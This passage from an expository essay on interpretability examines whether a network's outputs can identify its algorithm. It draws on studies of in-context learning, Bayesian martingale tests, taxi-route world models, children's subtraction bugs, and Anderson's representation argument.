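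*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) identifies another property that separates in-context learning from gradient descent. When a transformer reads examples, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. When gradient descent trains a transformer, each layer's update also depends on the later layers, because the error passes back through them. A version of gradient descent without this dependence on later layers resembled in-context learning more closely inside the network. On one measure of how similarly the two procedures change a layer's output, where 1 is a perfect match, the average rose from 0.10 to 0.17. That is still low, and untrained networks, which can't learn in context, scored about as well as trained ones under ordinary gradient descent. Outputs alone can't test this property because it concerns how information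 flows inside the network.

### Bayesian prediction and the martingale test

Another common proposal is that in-context learning is Bayesian inference. A Bayesian predictor starts with a prior, which assigns a plausibility to each possible explanation of the data. As data arrive, it gives more weight to the explanations that fit them, and it predicts by taking a weighted average of the predictions of all the explanations. If every bias of a coin is equally plausible at first, the probability that the next toss is a 1 is (ones so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2), which is 3/5 after two ones in three tosses.

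There are as many Bayesian predictors as there are priors, so testing them one by one is hopeless. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a property that they share whenever the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same observations is equally probable. Independent tosses of one coin are exchangeable. The martingale property is

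p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) for all n and k,

where z₁, …, zₙ are the observations so far and Zₙ₊ₖ is the one k places ahead. In words, a predictor that has seen n observations must give the same forecast for the next one as for any later one. The proof is short. If order doesn't matter, we can swap observation n + 1 with observation n + k without changing any probability.

In the coin example, the forecast for the fifth toss is an average over what the fourth might be. The fourth is a 1 with probability 3/5, which would raise the forecast to 4/6, and a 0 with probability 2/5, which would lower it to 3/6. The average is 3/5 again. A different predictor might give a 1 a probability of 70% after a 1 and 40% after a 0. If the last toss was a 1, its forecast for the next toss is 70%, but its forecast for the one after that is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 61%. No Bayesian who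 treats the tosses as exchangeable could give these two tosses different forecasts, whatever the prior.

Falck and colleagues gave a language model some observations, told it that they were independent draws from one source, and had it generate more. They repeated this up to 200 times, shuffling the observations before each run so that the results didn't depend on one order. One test compared the average of the first half of the generated values with the average of the second half, and another checked whether neighbouring values were more strongly related than distant ones. They ran a Bayesian model through the same procedure to get a 95% range for each statistic, because even a perfect Bayesian model's samples vary by chance.

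They used three kinds of data:

- **Coin tosses.** The models saw 50 tosses of a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. When they generated 25 more, most models stayed within the range, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100 more, violations became more frequent. In a longer run, with 1,000 tosses generated after 100 observed, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B drifted steadily toward producing more 1s.
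- **Gaussian numbers.** The models saw 100 draws from a bell curve with mean −1 and variance 1, and generated 50 more. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property.
- **Medical records in words.** The models saw invented patients, each with or without a fever and with or without a disease. The disease had a probability of 70% with a fever and 30% without. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated from the Bayesian reference.

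GPT-3.5 passed the martingale checks on the Gaussian data, but the variance of its generated numbers was too low, at 0.71. A Bayesian who knows that the true variance is 1 must generate numbers with a variance greater than 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the true variance.

Falck and colleagues also measured how fast the models' uncertainty shrank as they saw more tosses of a fair coin. For any well-behaved Bayesian, the squared error of the estimated bias falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tosses. Uncertainty shrank more slowly than this in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. GPT-3 with 170 billion parameters and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate and were among the best at satisfying the martingale property.

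Falck and colleagues conclude that no single prior is likely to explain GPT-3.5's results. A strong prior near the true bias would explain its overconfidence after few tosses, but would also keep it confident after more tosses, when it was less certain than an ordinary Bayesian.

A more serious objection is that Bayesian inference need not assume exchangeability. A perfect Bayesian who suspects that the tosses come in streaks can violate the martingale property. A language model is trained on text where order nearly always matters, so it may not treat the tosses as independent even when told that they are. The test therefore excludes only Bayesian inference that treats the examples as exchangeable.

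### The cost of order sensitivity

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models aren't exact Bayesian predictors of exchangeable data. They use log loss to measure how much worse this makes the models' predictions. If a predictor gave probability *q* to what happened, its log loss is −log₂ *q* bits, so a forecast of 50% has a log loss of one bit whichever outcome occurs. On data that a Bayesian predictor describes correctly, a model's expected extra loss over that predictor equals the sum, over all predictions, of the expected Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their forecasts. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

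They then split the extra loss in two:

average loss of one ordering = loss of the averaged prediction + order-averaging gain.

We compute the averaged prediction by running the model on many orderings and averaging its probabilities. The gain is never negative, and it is zero if order doesn't affect the predictions.

Suppose the Bayesian probability of a 1 is 50%, and a model gives 60% for one ordering of the examples and 40% for another. The average of the two predictions is exactly right. With either ordering alone, the model's expected loss is about 0.03 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's loss of one bit. The swing of 20 percentage points is an obvious violation of order invariance, but it accounts for only about 3% of the total loss.

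In the experiments, the losses were mostly of this size or smaller. After 256 coin tosses, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.020 bits per prediction relative to the Bayesian predictor, and the 14-billion-parameter version lost 0.011. With four possible symbols instead of two, the losses were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These scores were computed after mixing 1% of a uniform guess into each prediction as a safeguard. The loss isn't always negligible, though. When the researchers shuffled pieces of evidence in a question-answering task, averaging over the orders improved Qwen2.5-7B's predictions by about 0.15 bits per token.

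Chlon and colleagues also looked for the source of the order sensitivity. Transformers use a positional encoding, which marks each token with its place in the sequence. The researchers kept Qwen2.5-7B's weights fixed and restarted the position count at the beginning of each example, so the eighth example had the same position numbers as the first. The variance of the predictions across orderings fell by a factor of about 21. The predictions also became slightly worse, so the position numbers had carried some useful information. In a control task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

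Small transformers trained from scratch on coin tosses gave the same result. Without a positional encoding, the variance across orderings was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. With any of four common encodings, it was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. The first result was expected, because the researchers had built the networks so that order could affect them only through the encoding. But it shows that order sensitivity can come from the way a network takes in its examples. When it does, an auxiliary assumption may be wrong instead of the Bayesian candidate.

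The refutation holds against the exact claim, since both sides agree that these models don't compute the Bayesian answer for every ordering. The claim that their predictions are nearly as good as a Bayesian's still stands, but it concerns only the quality of the predictions. A network could match a Bayesian's log loss on coin tosses with a quite different procedure. Deciding between Bayesian and non-Bayesian procedures by how closely they fit the network's predictions is a separate question.

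The reply also does not address part of the original evidence. Falck and colleagues had already shuffled the observations in their martingale checks, so the violations they found aren't just an effect of order. Falck and colleagues measured how models drift over values the models generate themselves, while Chlon and colleagues scored the next prediction after data from outside. A model can predict the next toss well and still drift when it continues the sequence from its own outputs, because small errors feed into later predictions. The two papers also tested different language models, and running the martingale checks on Qwen2.5 with the position counts restarted would help.

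### Different routes to the same state

The third case concerns world models. A language model that learns to predict legal chess moves may have learned to track the board, or it may have picked up habits that usually produce legal moves. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) test for this difference in deterministic finite automata, which are worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

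The property comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem of the 1950s: two sequences lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are valid after both. For brackets, `()(` and `(()` both leave one bracket open, so anything that completes one completes the other. Every algorithm that chooses its continuations by the true current state must treat such sequences alike, however it stores the state. Both depth trackers from the bracket example would therefore pass a test for this property.

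A simpler test checks only whether the model's next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect 4, a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, to show how misleading this test can be. If each column holds 1,000 discs and play continues until the board is full, a predictor that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Telling two positions apart may require a continuation of hundreds of moves.

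Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. They represented the streets as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, and wrote each ride as an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". They trained transformers to predict the next turn, each on one of three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths computed after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks.

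The models were excellent by the usual standards. Nearly every next turn they predicted was legal, and between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest path 97% of the time on trips that were not in its training data.

For the state test, the researchers chose a state (a current intersection plus a destination) and two different routes that led there. They sampled 30 continuations from the model after the first route. The model passed only if it gave every turn in those continuations a probability above 1% after the second route. A companion test checked whether the model could tell different states apart. The table gives the share of same-state tests that each model passed, the share of truly distinguishing continuations that it recognised, and the share of its routes that were still valid when the researchers forced detours.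 At each turn, with the stated probability, they replaced the model's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a route to the destination.

| Training routes | Same state, same continuations | Different states told apart | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 10% | 20% | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 5% | 24% | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% |
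| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

A driver with a correct map would get every route right in every column. The models trained on shortest paths failed about a third of their trips when only 1% of turns were detours.

Vafa and colleagues used a control to show that the random-walk model's errors were not just occasional misreported turns by a system that otherwise follows the right map. They reconstructed the street map implied by the model's routes and found streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Then they took correct routes, added random errors at the same rate as the model's, and reconstructed a map from those. The second map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

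A transformer can pass the test, even though its computations are approximate. Vafa and colleagues also tested two networks trained on Othello, a board game whose rules fit the same framework. The one trained on computer-generated games scored 98% on the same-state test and at least 99% on the tests for telling states apart, and it kept playing legally after almost any detour. The one trained on championship games scored 0% on the same-state test and broke down after a few detours, although the two networks scored about equally on the older tests.

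### How large must a violation be?

The invariances in these proofs are exact, and no real network satisfies any of them exactly. Even ordinary batch gradient descent gives very slightly different results when we shuffle the batch, because computers round the numbers they add. If any violation were enough to exclude an algorithm, the test would wrongly exclude this implementation of gradient descent. We therefore need to know whether the network approximates an algorithm in the class, and the proofs don't cover approximations.

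Small errors can also add up to a large failure. Falck and colleagues point out that if a model departs from Bayesian prediction with probability *p* at each step, the chance of at least one departure in *m* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ. With *p* at 1%, that is 22% for 25 steps and 63% for 100. For this reason they rely mainly on short continuations, discard outliers, and work out how large a violation can be and still be harmless. For the check on neighbouring values, they count a violation as harmless if it is well below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of observations. They draw a band of 0.1/*n*, which is 0.002 after 50 observations.

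The same arithmetic applies to the taxi test. If the 30 continuations have 50 turns each, a pass requires 1,500 correct judgements in a row. A model that made one independent error in about every 2,200 judgements would fail half the time, which matches the random-walk model's score of 50%. That model also handled detours far better than the others, so its score may reflect rare errors more than the lack of a map, although the map reconstruction is evidence against this reading. The 1% cut-off also affects the score, since a turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other counts as a failure. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes such thresholds as sensitive and proposes a method without them, which searches for sequences on which the model makes errors.

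Different groups of researchers judge whether a violation is large by different measures: the order sensitivity of related algorithms, the range of a reference Bayesian, the extra log loss, or failure on a slightly different task. Log loss is the right measure for predictive accuracy but a poor one for identifying algorithms, since the 20-point swing adds only 0.03 bits. The random-error control in the taxi study is closer to what we need, because it compares the network's violations with those that a flawed version of the candidate would produce.

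A defender of the approximate claim also has to say in advance how rough the approximation may be. Otherwise any violation could be dismissed as approximation error, so no output could count against the claim. Once the defender sets a limit, the original method works again, because approximate algorithms also have provable properties. For example, Chlon and colleagues prove that if a model's predictions are within an average KL divergence of δ nats from those of a predictor that ignores order, then the average squared difference between the model's predictions for two random orderings is at most 2δ. For a coin toss, this difference is the gap between the two predicted probabilities of heads.

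If δ is 0.020 bits (0.014 nats), as measured for Qwen2.5-7B, the typical gap can be as large as 17 percentage points. A model whose forecast typically moved by 30 points would be more than 0.020 bits from every predictor that ignores order. The bound doesn't require a Bayesian predictor, so it also applies to approximate batch gradient descent.

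## The view that outputs can identify the algorithm by closeness of fit

The tests so far rule algorithms out. The more ambitious view is that we can also identify which algorithm the network uses, by measuring how closely each candidate reproduces the network's outputs. Researchers used this method to study schoolchildren long before they applied it to neural networks.

### Bugs in children's arithmetic

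In the 1970s, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, were building computer tutors meant to work out why a pupil's answer was wrong. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of the school year that his errors were random. He once added 2975 and 1828 and got 3191. Whenever a column's sum was ten or more, he wrote down the carry and dropped the units digit, so he wrote 1 for both 5 + 8 = 13 and 9 + 8 = 17. He made the same mistake in multiplication. The researchers concluded that pupils are good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones.

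*Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (Brown and Burton, 1978) represents a skill such as subtraction as a set of linked smaller procedures that a computer can run. It calls a small fault in a procedure a bug. Replacing a procedure with a faulty version makes the computer give the answers that a pupil with that bug would give. To diagnose a pupil, the program looks for a bug, or a combination of bugs, that reproduces the pupil's answers.

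For example, one pupil might take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. Another might borrow ten when necessary but forget to take one from the next column.

| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller from larger | Borrows without taking one away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 − 34 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 61 − 36 | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| 632 − 274 | 358 | 442 | 468 |

An answer of 35 to the second problem would show that the pupil has a bug but not which one, because 6 − 1 and 11 − 6 are both 5. The third problem distinguishes between the two bugs. Brown and Burton also used their program to generate tests made of diagnostic problems like this one.

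Bugs can combine. For 463 − 28, a pupil who takes the smaller digit from the larger gets 445. If she also takes one from any digit that has nothing below it, she gets 345. Combinations let the program explain more pupils, but a hundred single bugs can form 4,950 pairs, and one of those may fit a short test by chance.

Brown and Burton tried the program on 20,000 test items from 1,300 pupils. In later work, Brown and VanLehn report that the program and its successor had analysed thousands of pupils' work and produced a large catalogue of subtraction bugs. But many pupils didn't match anything in the catalogue. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that programs of this kind could not diagnose about half of the children they analysed. (This is John Burton, not Richard.)

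The undiagnosed pupils may have had bugs that nobody had listed, switched between procedures, or been careless. The boy with the carries may also have used two procedures. His bug would give 11 for 17 + 8, but he gave the right answer. Brown and colleagues suggest that he did easy sums in a different way, perhaps by counting on his fingers.

### Transformers that learn linear regression

In linear regression, each answer is a weighted sum of input numbers, and the problem is to find the weights from examples. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, trained transformers on prompts containing 40 examples, with eight input numbers each. They drew new weights at random for each prompt, so the network had to infer them from the examples read so far.

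Their candidates included:

- **Least squares**, which chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples. With fewer than eight examples, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and it chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares.
- **Ridge regression**, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights, so it prefers smaller weights even if they fit a little worse.
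- **Gradient descent**, either one step on all the examples together or one pass through them one at a time.
- **Nearest neighbours**, which averages the answers of the three most similar examples.

Suppose each input has two numbers, and the prompt contains one example, with input (1, 1) and answer 2. Least squares gives the weights (1, 1). Ridge regression with λ = 1 gives (0.67, 0.67). One step of gradient descent from zero, with a learning rate of 0.1, gives (0.4, 0.4). If the next input is (1, 0), the three methods predict 1, 0.67 and 0.4.

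Akyürek and colleagues used two measures of distance between a pair of learners. Squared prediction difference is

SPD = average of (prediction of learner 1 − prediction of learner 2)²,

where the average is over many prompts and questions. For the question in our example, the difference between least squares and ridge regression is (1 − 0.67)² = 0.11.

Implicit linear weight difference is

ILWD = average of the squared distance between the weights of learner 1 and the weights of learner 2.

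A transformer doesn't output weights, so the researchers gave it extra questions after the same prompt and found the weights that best reproduced its answers. Both measures therefore need only outputs. In our example, the squared distance between the weights is (0.33)² + (0.33)² = 0.22.

When the examples had no noise, a 16-layer transformer almost matched least squares. By both measures, the distance divided by the number of inputs was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. The other candidates were clearly further away, especially nearest neighbours. The match held even with fewer than eight examples, when many other weights would also have fit the examples perfectly.

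When the researchers added random noise to the answers, the best match was ridge regression. At every noise level they tried, the best λ was the noise variance divided by the variance of the true weights, which is the value a Bayesian who knew both variances would use. With no noise, this λ is zero and ridge regression becomes least squares, so the two results are consistent.

The best match also depended on the number of layers. In an experiment without noise, on prompts with too few examples to determine the weights, they found:

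| Layers | Closest candidate |
|---|---|
| 1 | one step of gradient descent |
| 2 to 4 | ridge regression |
| 8 or more | least squares |

Akyürek and colleagues say that gradient descent matched the one-layer networks better than the other candidates did, but not closely in absolute terms. The subtraction programs would not have diagnosed a pupil whose answers matched the best candidate this poorly.

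Ridge regression also has an unfair advantage here, because λ is adjustable. Least squares is ridge regression with λ = 0, so ridge regression with the best λ can never fit worse than least squares. Adjusting λ can also make ridge regression match other candidates on some prompts. In our example, ridge regression with λ = 3 gives the weights (0.4, 0.4), the same as gradient descent. The two differ if the example is instead (2, 2) with answer 4, where ridge regression gives 0.73 for each weight and gradient descent gives 1.6. Choosing λ on some prompts and comparing the candidates on others would be fairer.

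These networks had learned only regression, so the results don't carry over directly to language models. Least squares and ridge regression ignore the order of the examples, and the order test has ruled out such algorithms as exact descriptions of LLaMa-7B. Akyürek and colleagues say that matching outputs doesn't show how the network computes its predictions.

### Four candidates and their mixtures

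A network might use one algorithm for some inputs and another for others, or blend their predictions. Choosing the single algorithm that best fits the outputs would miss this.

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), Park, Lubana and colleagues studied this possibility with Markov chains, which are random sequences where the probabilities for the next item depend only on the current one. They created between 4 and 2,048 chains, each with ten possible items and its own random table of probabilities. They then trained two-layer transformers to predict the next item in sequences of 512 items, each generated by one of the chains. The sequences had no labels showing which chain had generated them.

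Their four candidate algorithms differ in two ways. A unigram algorithm uses only how often each item has appeared in the prompt, while a bigram algorithm uses how often each item has followed each other item. An inference algorithm estimates the probabilities from the prompt alone, while a retrieval algorithm averages the predictions of the training chains it has memorised, weighting each chain by how likely it is to have produced the prompt.

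Suppose there are only two items, A and B, and two equally common training chains. One chain changes letter 90% of the time and the other 20%. The prompt is A B A B A. The table shows the probability that each algorithm assigns to B as the next letter.

| Algorithm | Reasoning | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | Two of the five letters are B | 40% |
| Unigram retrieval | Both chains produce A and B equally often, so neither is more likely | 55% |
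| Bigram inference | A has been followed by B twice and by A never; add one to each count | 75% |
| Bigram retrieval | The prompt almost certainly came from the first chain | 90% |

Park and colleagues first used tests that can exclude algorithms. They shuffled the prompt, which should barely affect a unigram algorithm's predictions but ruin a bigram algorithm's. They also checked whether the network's predictions for a new chain were closer to the training chains than to fresh random chains, as we would expect from retrieval.

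Then they fitted a mixture. They looked for four weights, none negative and adding up to 1, that minimised the average of

(network's probabilities − weighted average of the four algorithms' probabilities)²

over sequences from 300 chains. One prompt would not be enough. In our example, a network that gave 30% weight to unigram inference and 70% to bigram retrieval would predict B with probability 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 90% = 75%, exactly as bigram inference does. On many varied prompts, the two would usually differ.

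The mixtures fitted very closely. The remaining error was typically about 0.001, on a scale where probabilities add up to 1, and rose to about 0.005 in networks that were changing from one algorithm to another.

Which algorithm fit best depended on how long the network had trained and on how many chains. With 64 training chains, the network began with unigram inference and then switched to bigram inference. After about 1,000 training steps, it slowly moved to bigram retrieval, which made its predictions better on the training chains and worse on new ones. With four chains, the network settled firmly on bigram retrieval. With 2,048, bigram retrieval did not noticeably appear before training ended.

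The best-fitting algorithm could also change with the length of the prompt, even though the network's weights stayed the same. After long training on 32 chains, a network relied on bigram retrieval for short prompts and moved toward unigram inference for longer ones. Its predictions on new chains therefore got worse and then better as the prompt grew. With a longer prompt, retrieval converges on the most similar training chain, which usually predicts a new chain less well than the average of all the training chains does.

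The algorithm also depended on the network's width. Bigram inference appeared in the standard network with 64 chains, but a network four times as wide needed 1,024. Park and colleagues think the wider network could memorise chains more quickly, so it used retrieval more often.

### Later work on the same question

Park and colleagues fitted the four mixture weights separately at each stage of training and for each number of chains. Three of the weights are free, since the four must sum to 1, so the mixture has many free parameters with which to fit. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used a harder test in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained transformers on a simpler version of the Markov task, in which the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. They also trained transformers on regression and classification tasks.

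They used two candidates. The memorising predictor considers only the tasks in the training data. The generalising predictor considers every task that could have been drawn from the same source. To place a network *h* between the generalising predictor G and the memorising predictor M, they calculated

relative distance = ½ × [1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)],

where *d* is a measure of how much two sets of predictions differ. The result is 0 if the network matches G and 1 if it matches M.

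Relative distance alone can mislead. Suppose the two predictors are 1 unit apart, and the network is 5 units from G and 4.1 from M. Its relative distance is 0.95, which makes it look like an almost pure memoriser, but it is further from both predictors than they are from each other. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore report the absolute distances too.

They then derived a formula for how much weight each predictor should get, based on how well it fits the training data and how complex it is. The formula has only three free parameters, which cover all amounts of training and numbers of tasks. Its predictions closely matched the networks' outputs, including in conditions they had not used to fit the parameters. A match like this is much harder to get by luck than one that comes from fitting new weights for each condition.

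*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) returns to Markov chains with four similar predictors. During training, the network's loss levelled off several times, each time near the loss of one of the predictors, as if the network were moving from one strategy to the next. But when there were many training chains, the network resembled both unigram predictors. Both gave every item nearly equal probability, so they were also close to each other. When two candidates are this close, a good fit to one isn't much evidence against the other.

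### Likelihood comparison

We can measure how strongly outputs favour one candidate over another by comparing likelihoods. A candidate's likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed outputs. Suppose we give a network the prompt A B A B A 20 times, and it answers B 15 times and A 5 times. Bigram inference gives B a probability of 75%, so its likelihood is 0.75¹⁵ × 0.25⁵. This is about 5.5 times the likelihood of unigram retrieval, 6 times that of bigram retrieval and 156 times that of unigram inference.

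So bigram inference wins, but two of its rivals are still plausible. If we had reported only the winner, we would have hidden this.

Some candidate algorithms predict a single answer instead of probabilities. A bug in subtraction, for example, predicts exactly what the pupil will write, so one careless slip would give the right bug a likelihood of zero. We can avoid this by assuming that the pupil gives the bug's answer 95% of the time, say, and some other answer otherwise. This is an auxiliary assumption, and a different slip rate may change how strongly the answers favour one bug over another.

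If we can see the network's probabilities, we can calculate the KL divergence between them and each candidate's instead of sampling answers. With enough samples, the candidate with the highest likelihood is also the one with the lowest KL divergence from the network.

### Model recovery

Before trusting a comparison of how well candidate algorithms fit, we should check that it picks the right one when we know the answer. This check is called model recovery. We simulate outputs from one candidate, fit all the candidates to them, and record which one the comparison picks. We repeat this many times for each candidate.

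The table below is an illustration, not a result from any of these studies. It shows what would happen if we simulated 20 answers to A B A B A from each of the four algorithms above and chose the one with the highest likelihood. Each row shows the true algorithm and how often each candidate wins. (I.e., a perfect contest would have 100% on the diagonal. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

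| True algorithm | Unigram inference wins | Unigram retrieval wins | Bigram inference wins | Bigram retrieval wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | 76% | 24% | 1% | 0% |
| Unigram retrieval | 25% | 62% | 12% | 0% |
| Bigram inference | 0% | 21% | 56% | 23% |
| Bigram retrieval | 0% | 0% | 13% | 87% |

If bigram inference is the true algorithm, the contest picks a different one 44% of the time. A researcher who saw this table would know to collect more answers or find better prompts. With 200 answers instead of 20, the contest would pick the right algorithm more than 97% of the time in every row. Better prompts can help even more, just as 632 − 274 distinguishes two subtraction bugs that give the same answer to 61 − 36.

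In a related check, Park and colleagues added four arbitrary candidates to their mixture, including one that always predicts the same item with certainty. The arbitrary candidates got almost no weight, and the original four got about the same weights as before. This shows that the method doesn't favour absurd candidates, but not that it can tell plausible ones apart. To test that, we could generate outputs from a known mixture, such as 70% bigram retrieval and 30% unigram inference, and see whether the fit recovers those weights.

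### When the true algorithm is not on the list

Model recovery can't show that we've missed a candidate, since we simulate only the ones on our list. Suppose a network uses the mixture of 30% unigram inference and 70% bigram retrieval, but we test only the four pure algorithms, and only on A B A B A. The network's answers would be indistinguishable from those of bigram inference. We would select bigram inference 56% of the time with 20 answers and nearly every time with 200, so more data would make us more confident in the wrong algorithm.

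The catalogue of subtraction bugs has the same limit, because Brown and VanLehn explain a pupil's errors as combinations of bugs from a list fixed in advance. Park and colleagues considered two more algorithms for their mixture but left them out because they added little, though one got some weight when there were many training chains.

One safeguard is to check that the best-fitting candidate fits well, and not only better than its rivals. The one-layer transformers fail this test, and the mixtures of Park and colleagues pass it easily. But a candidate that fits closely on the inputs used to choose it may not do so on quite different inputs, so it is worth testing on those too.

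Park and colleagues did this with the repeating sequence 0, 1, 2, which their chains would hardly ever produce. While the fit gave most weight to bigram inference, the network continued the pattern correctly. Later in training, after bigram retrieval had replaced bigram inference, the network continued with a different sequence, apparently from a similar training chain, and its accuracy fell from 100% to a third. The candidates predict both results.

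They also used the mixture weights fitted on training chains to predict how well the network would do on new chains. The predictions followed the rise and fall of its performance during training, which is good evidence that the four algorithms capture something real. They also found traces of memorised chains inside the network.

However, the network consistently did slightly better on new chains than the mixture predicted. Park and colleagues suspect that it relies on retrieval more when a sequence comes from a familiar chain. A mixture with the same weights for familiar and new chains can't do that. If they are right, the network's algorithm includes a step for recognising familiar sequences, which none of the four candidates has.

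## The view that outputs leave the algorithm open

A candidate can reproduce all of a network's outputs and still be the wrong algorithm, because another algorithm may reproduce them too. The two depth trackers for brackets are an example. In the 1970s, psychologists argued about how general this problem is, and one concluded that behaviour can never settle how a mind represents information.

### Anderson's argument

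Psychologists disagreed about how the mind stores images. Someone who remembers a chessboard might store something like a picture, or a set of abstract statements, such as that the knight attacks the king. Both sides had experiments that seemed to support them. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that no behavioural experiment could decide between them, because a theory of what the mind stores predicts nothing without a theory of the processes that use it. If we change the theory of what the mind stores, we can also change the theory of the processes so that the predictions stay the same.

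Anderson describes a mind with three kinds of process:

- Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal representation.
- Transformation, T, turns one internal representation into another.
- Decoding, D, turns an internal representation into a response.

Suppose a rival theory uses different representations. Let *f* be the function that translates each original representation into the rival's version, and let *f*⁻¹ translate back. We can then give the rival these processes:

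T\* = *f* ∘ T ∘ *f*⁻¹ and D\* = D ∘ *f*⁻¹,

where we apply the functions from right to left. To transform a representation, the rival translates it into the original form, applies the original transformation and translates the result. If T turns I₁ into I₂, then

T\*(*f*(I₁)) = *f*(T(*f*⁻¹(*f*(I₁)))) = *f*(T(I₁)) = *f*(I₂).

So the rival goes through a translated copy of every state. Its response is D\*(*f*(I₂)) = D(I₂), the same as the original's. An adding machine that works in Roman numerals could do this by translating XLVII and XXXVIII into 47 and 38, adding them, and translating 85 into LXXXV.

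The argument requires the function *f* to be one-to-one, so that the rival keeps every distinction the original keeps. It also requires both *f* and *f*⁻¹ to be computable, and the rival to encode each stimulus as the translation of the original's encoding, so that E\*(S) = *f*(E(S)). Anderson thinks a picture theory and a statement theory can still predict the same behaviour under these conditions, because statements can describe everything in a picture.

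Anderson argued that reaction times can't distinguish the two theories either. The theories go through matching steps, so they predict the same times if each T\* takes as long as the matching T. The rival has to fit two translations into that time, so we may need to assume that its basic operations are faster. Anderson accepted that knowledge of the brain could rule out this assumption, but he didn't think anyone had such knowledge.

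### Rotating the letter R

Anderson applied his construction to an experiment by Cooper and Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and said whether it was normal or a mirror image. In the picture theory, a person stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares. She turns the grid in small steps until it is upright, then compares it with a letter already in memory. A greater tilt requires more steps, so the answer takes longer.

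In the statement theory, she stores a list of the letter's line segments, their lengths, the angles between them and the angle of the whole letter. If she follows the formula for T\* literally, she converts this list into a grid, turns the grid slightly and converts it back. The new list differs from the old one only in the angle of the whole letter, so she can get the same result by changing that number by a few degrees. She can then repeat this step until the angle reaches zero.

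This answers the complaint that the imitations are contrived. The formula guarantees that at least one imitation exists, but there may be a much simpler one. Someone could still ask why she would change the angle in small steps instead of all at once, but Anderson replies that turning a grid in small steps is just as arbitrary.

He suggests two other ways of choosing between theories, parsimony and efficiency. If the same laws govern memory for words and memory for pictures, a single abstract format is the simpler explanation. But several formats may be more efficient. The programming language INTERLISP had separate formats for lists, arrays and strings of text because storing everything as lists would have made some calculations very slow, and a mind might have several formats for the same reason.

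Anderson's argument is compatible with the first of the four views. Equivalent theories make the same predictions, so an experiment that refutes one refutes them all. He says that a theory with equivalents "is perfectly capable of being tested and proven wrong".

### Replies from Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. He alleges five fallacies, one of which is the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. He argues that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively.

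For example, suppose people store a letter's tilt to the nearest 15 degrees under the statement theory, and on a grid fine enough to distinguish 40 degrees from 44 under the picture theory. Under the statement theory, people store both tilts as 45 degrees, so no one-to-one function connects the two theories' representations. The theories predict different confusions between tilts, and an experiment can test those predictions.

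This reply works against Anderson when each theory specifies what is stored. It works less well against a whole family of theories, because someone who thinks information is stored as statements can respond to a failed prediction by saying that the statements record the tilt to the nearest degree.

Pylyshyn objected to this freedom to adjust, first in a 1979 criticism of Anderson's claim and then more generally in *Computation and cognition* (Pylyshyn, 2010; first published in 1980). He calls it the "degrees of freedom" problem, because researchers who may adjust a theory afterwards can fit it to any particular set of observations. His remedy is to establish the mind's fixed basic operations, its functional architecture, separately from the algorithms that use them. He proposes that an operation belongs to the architecture only if a person's beliefs and goals can't influence it. A rival theory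 would then have to build its T\* from operations that we have other reasons to think the mind has.

We often know a neural network's architecture already, and it can help us choose between algorithms that the outputs can't tell apart. The left-to-right depth tracker has to take its steps in sequence, one for each bracket. In a three-layer transformer that answers in a single pass, the positions can exchange information only three times, so the network can't pass a running depth along 40 brackets one at a time. The all-at-once tracker is therefore the better candidate.

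### Weak and strong equivalence

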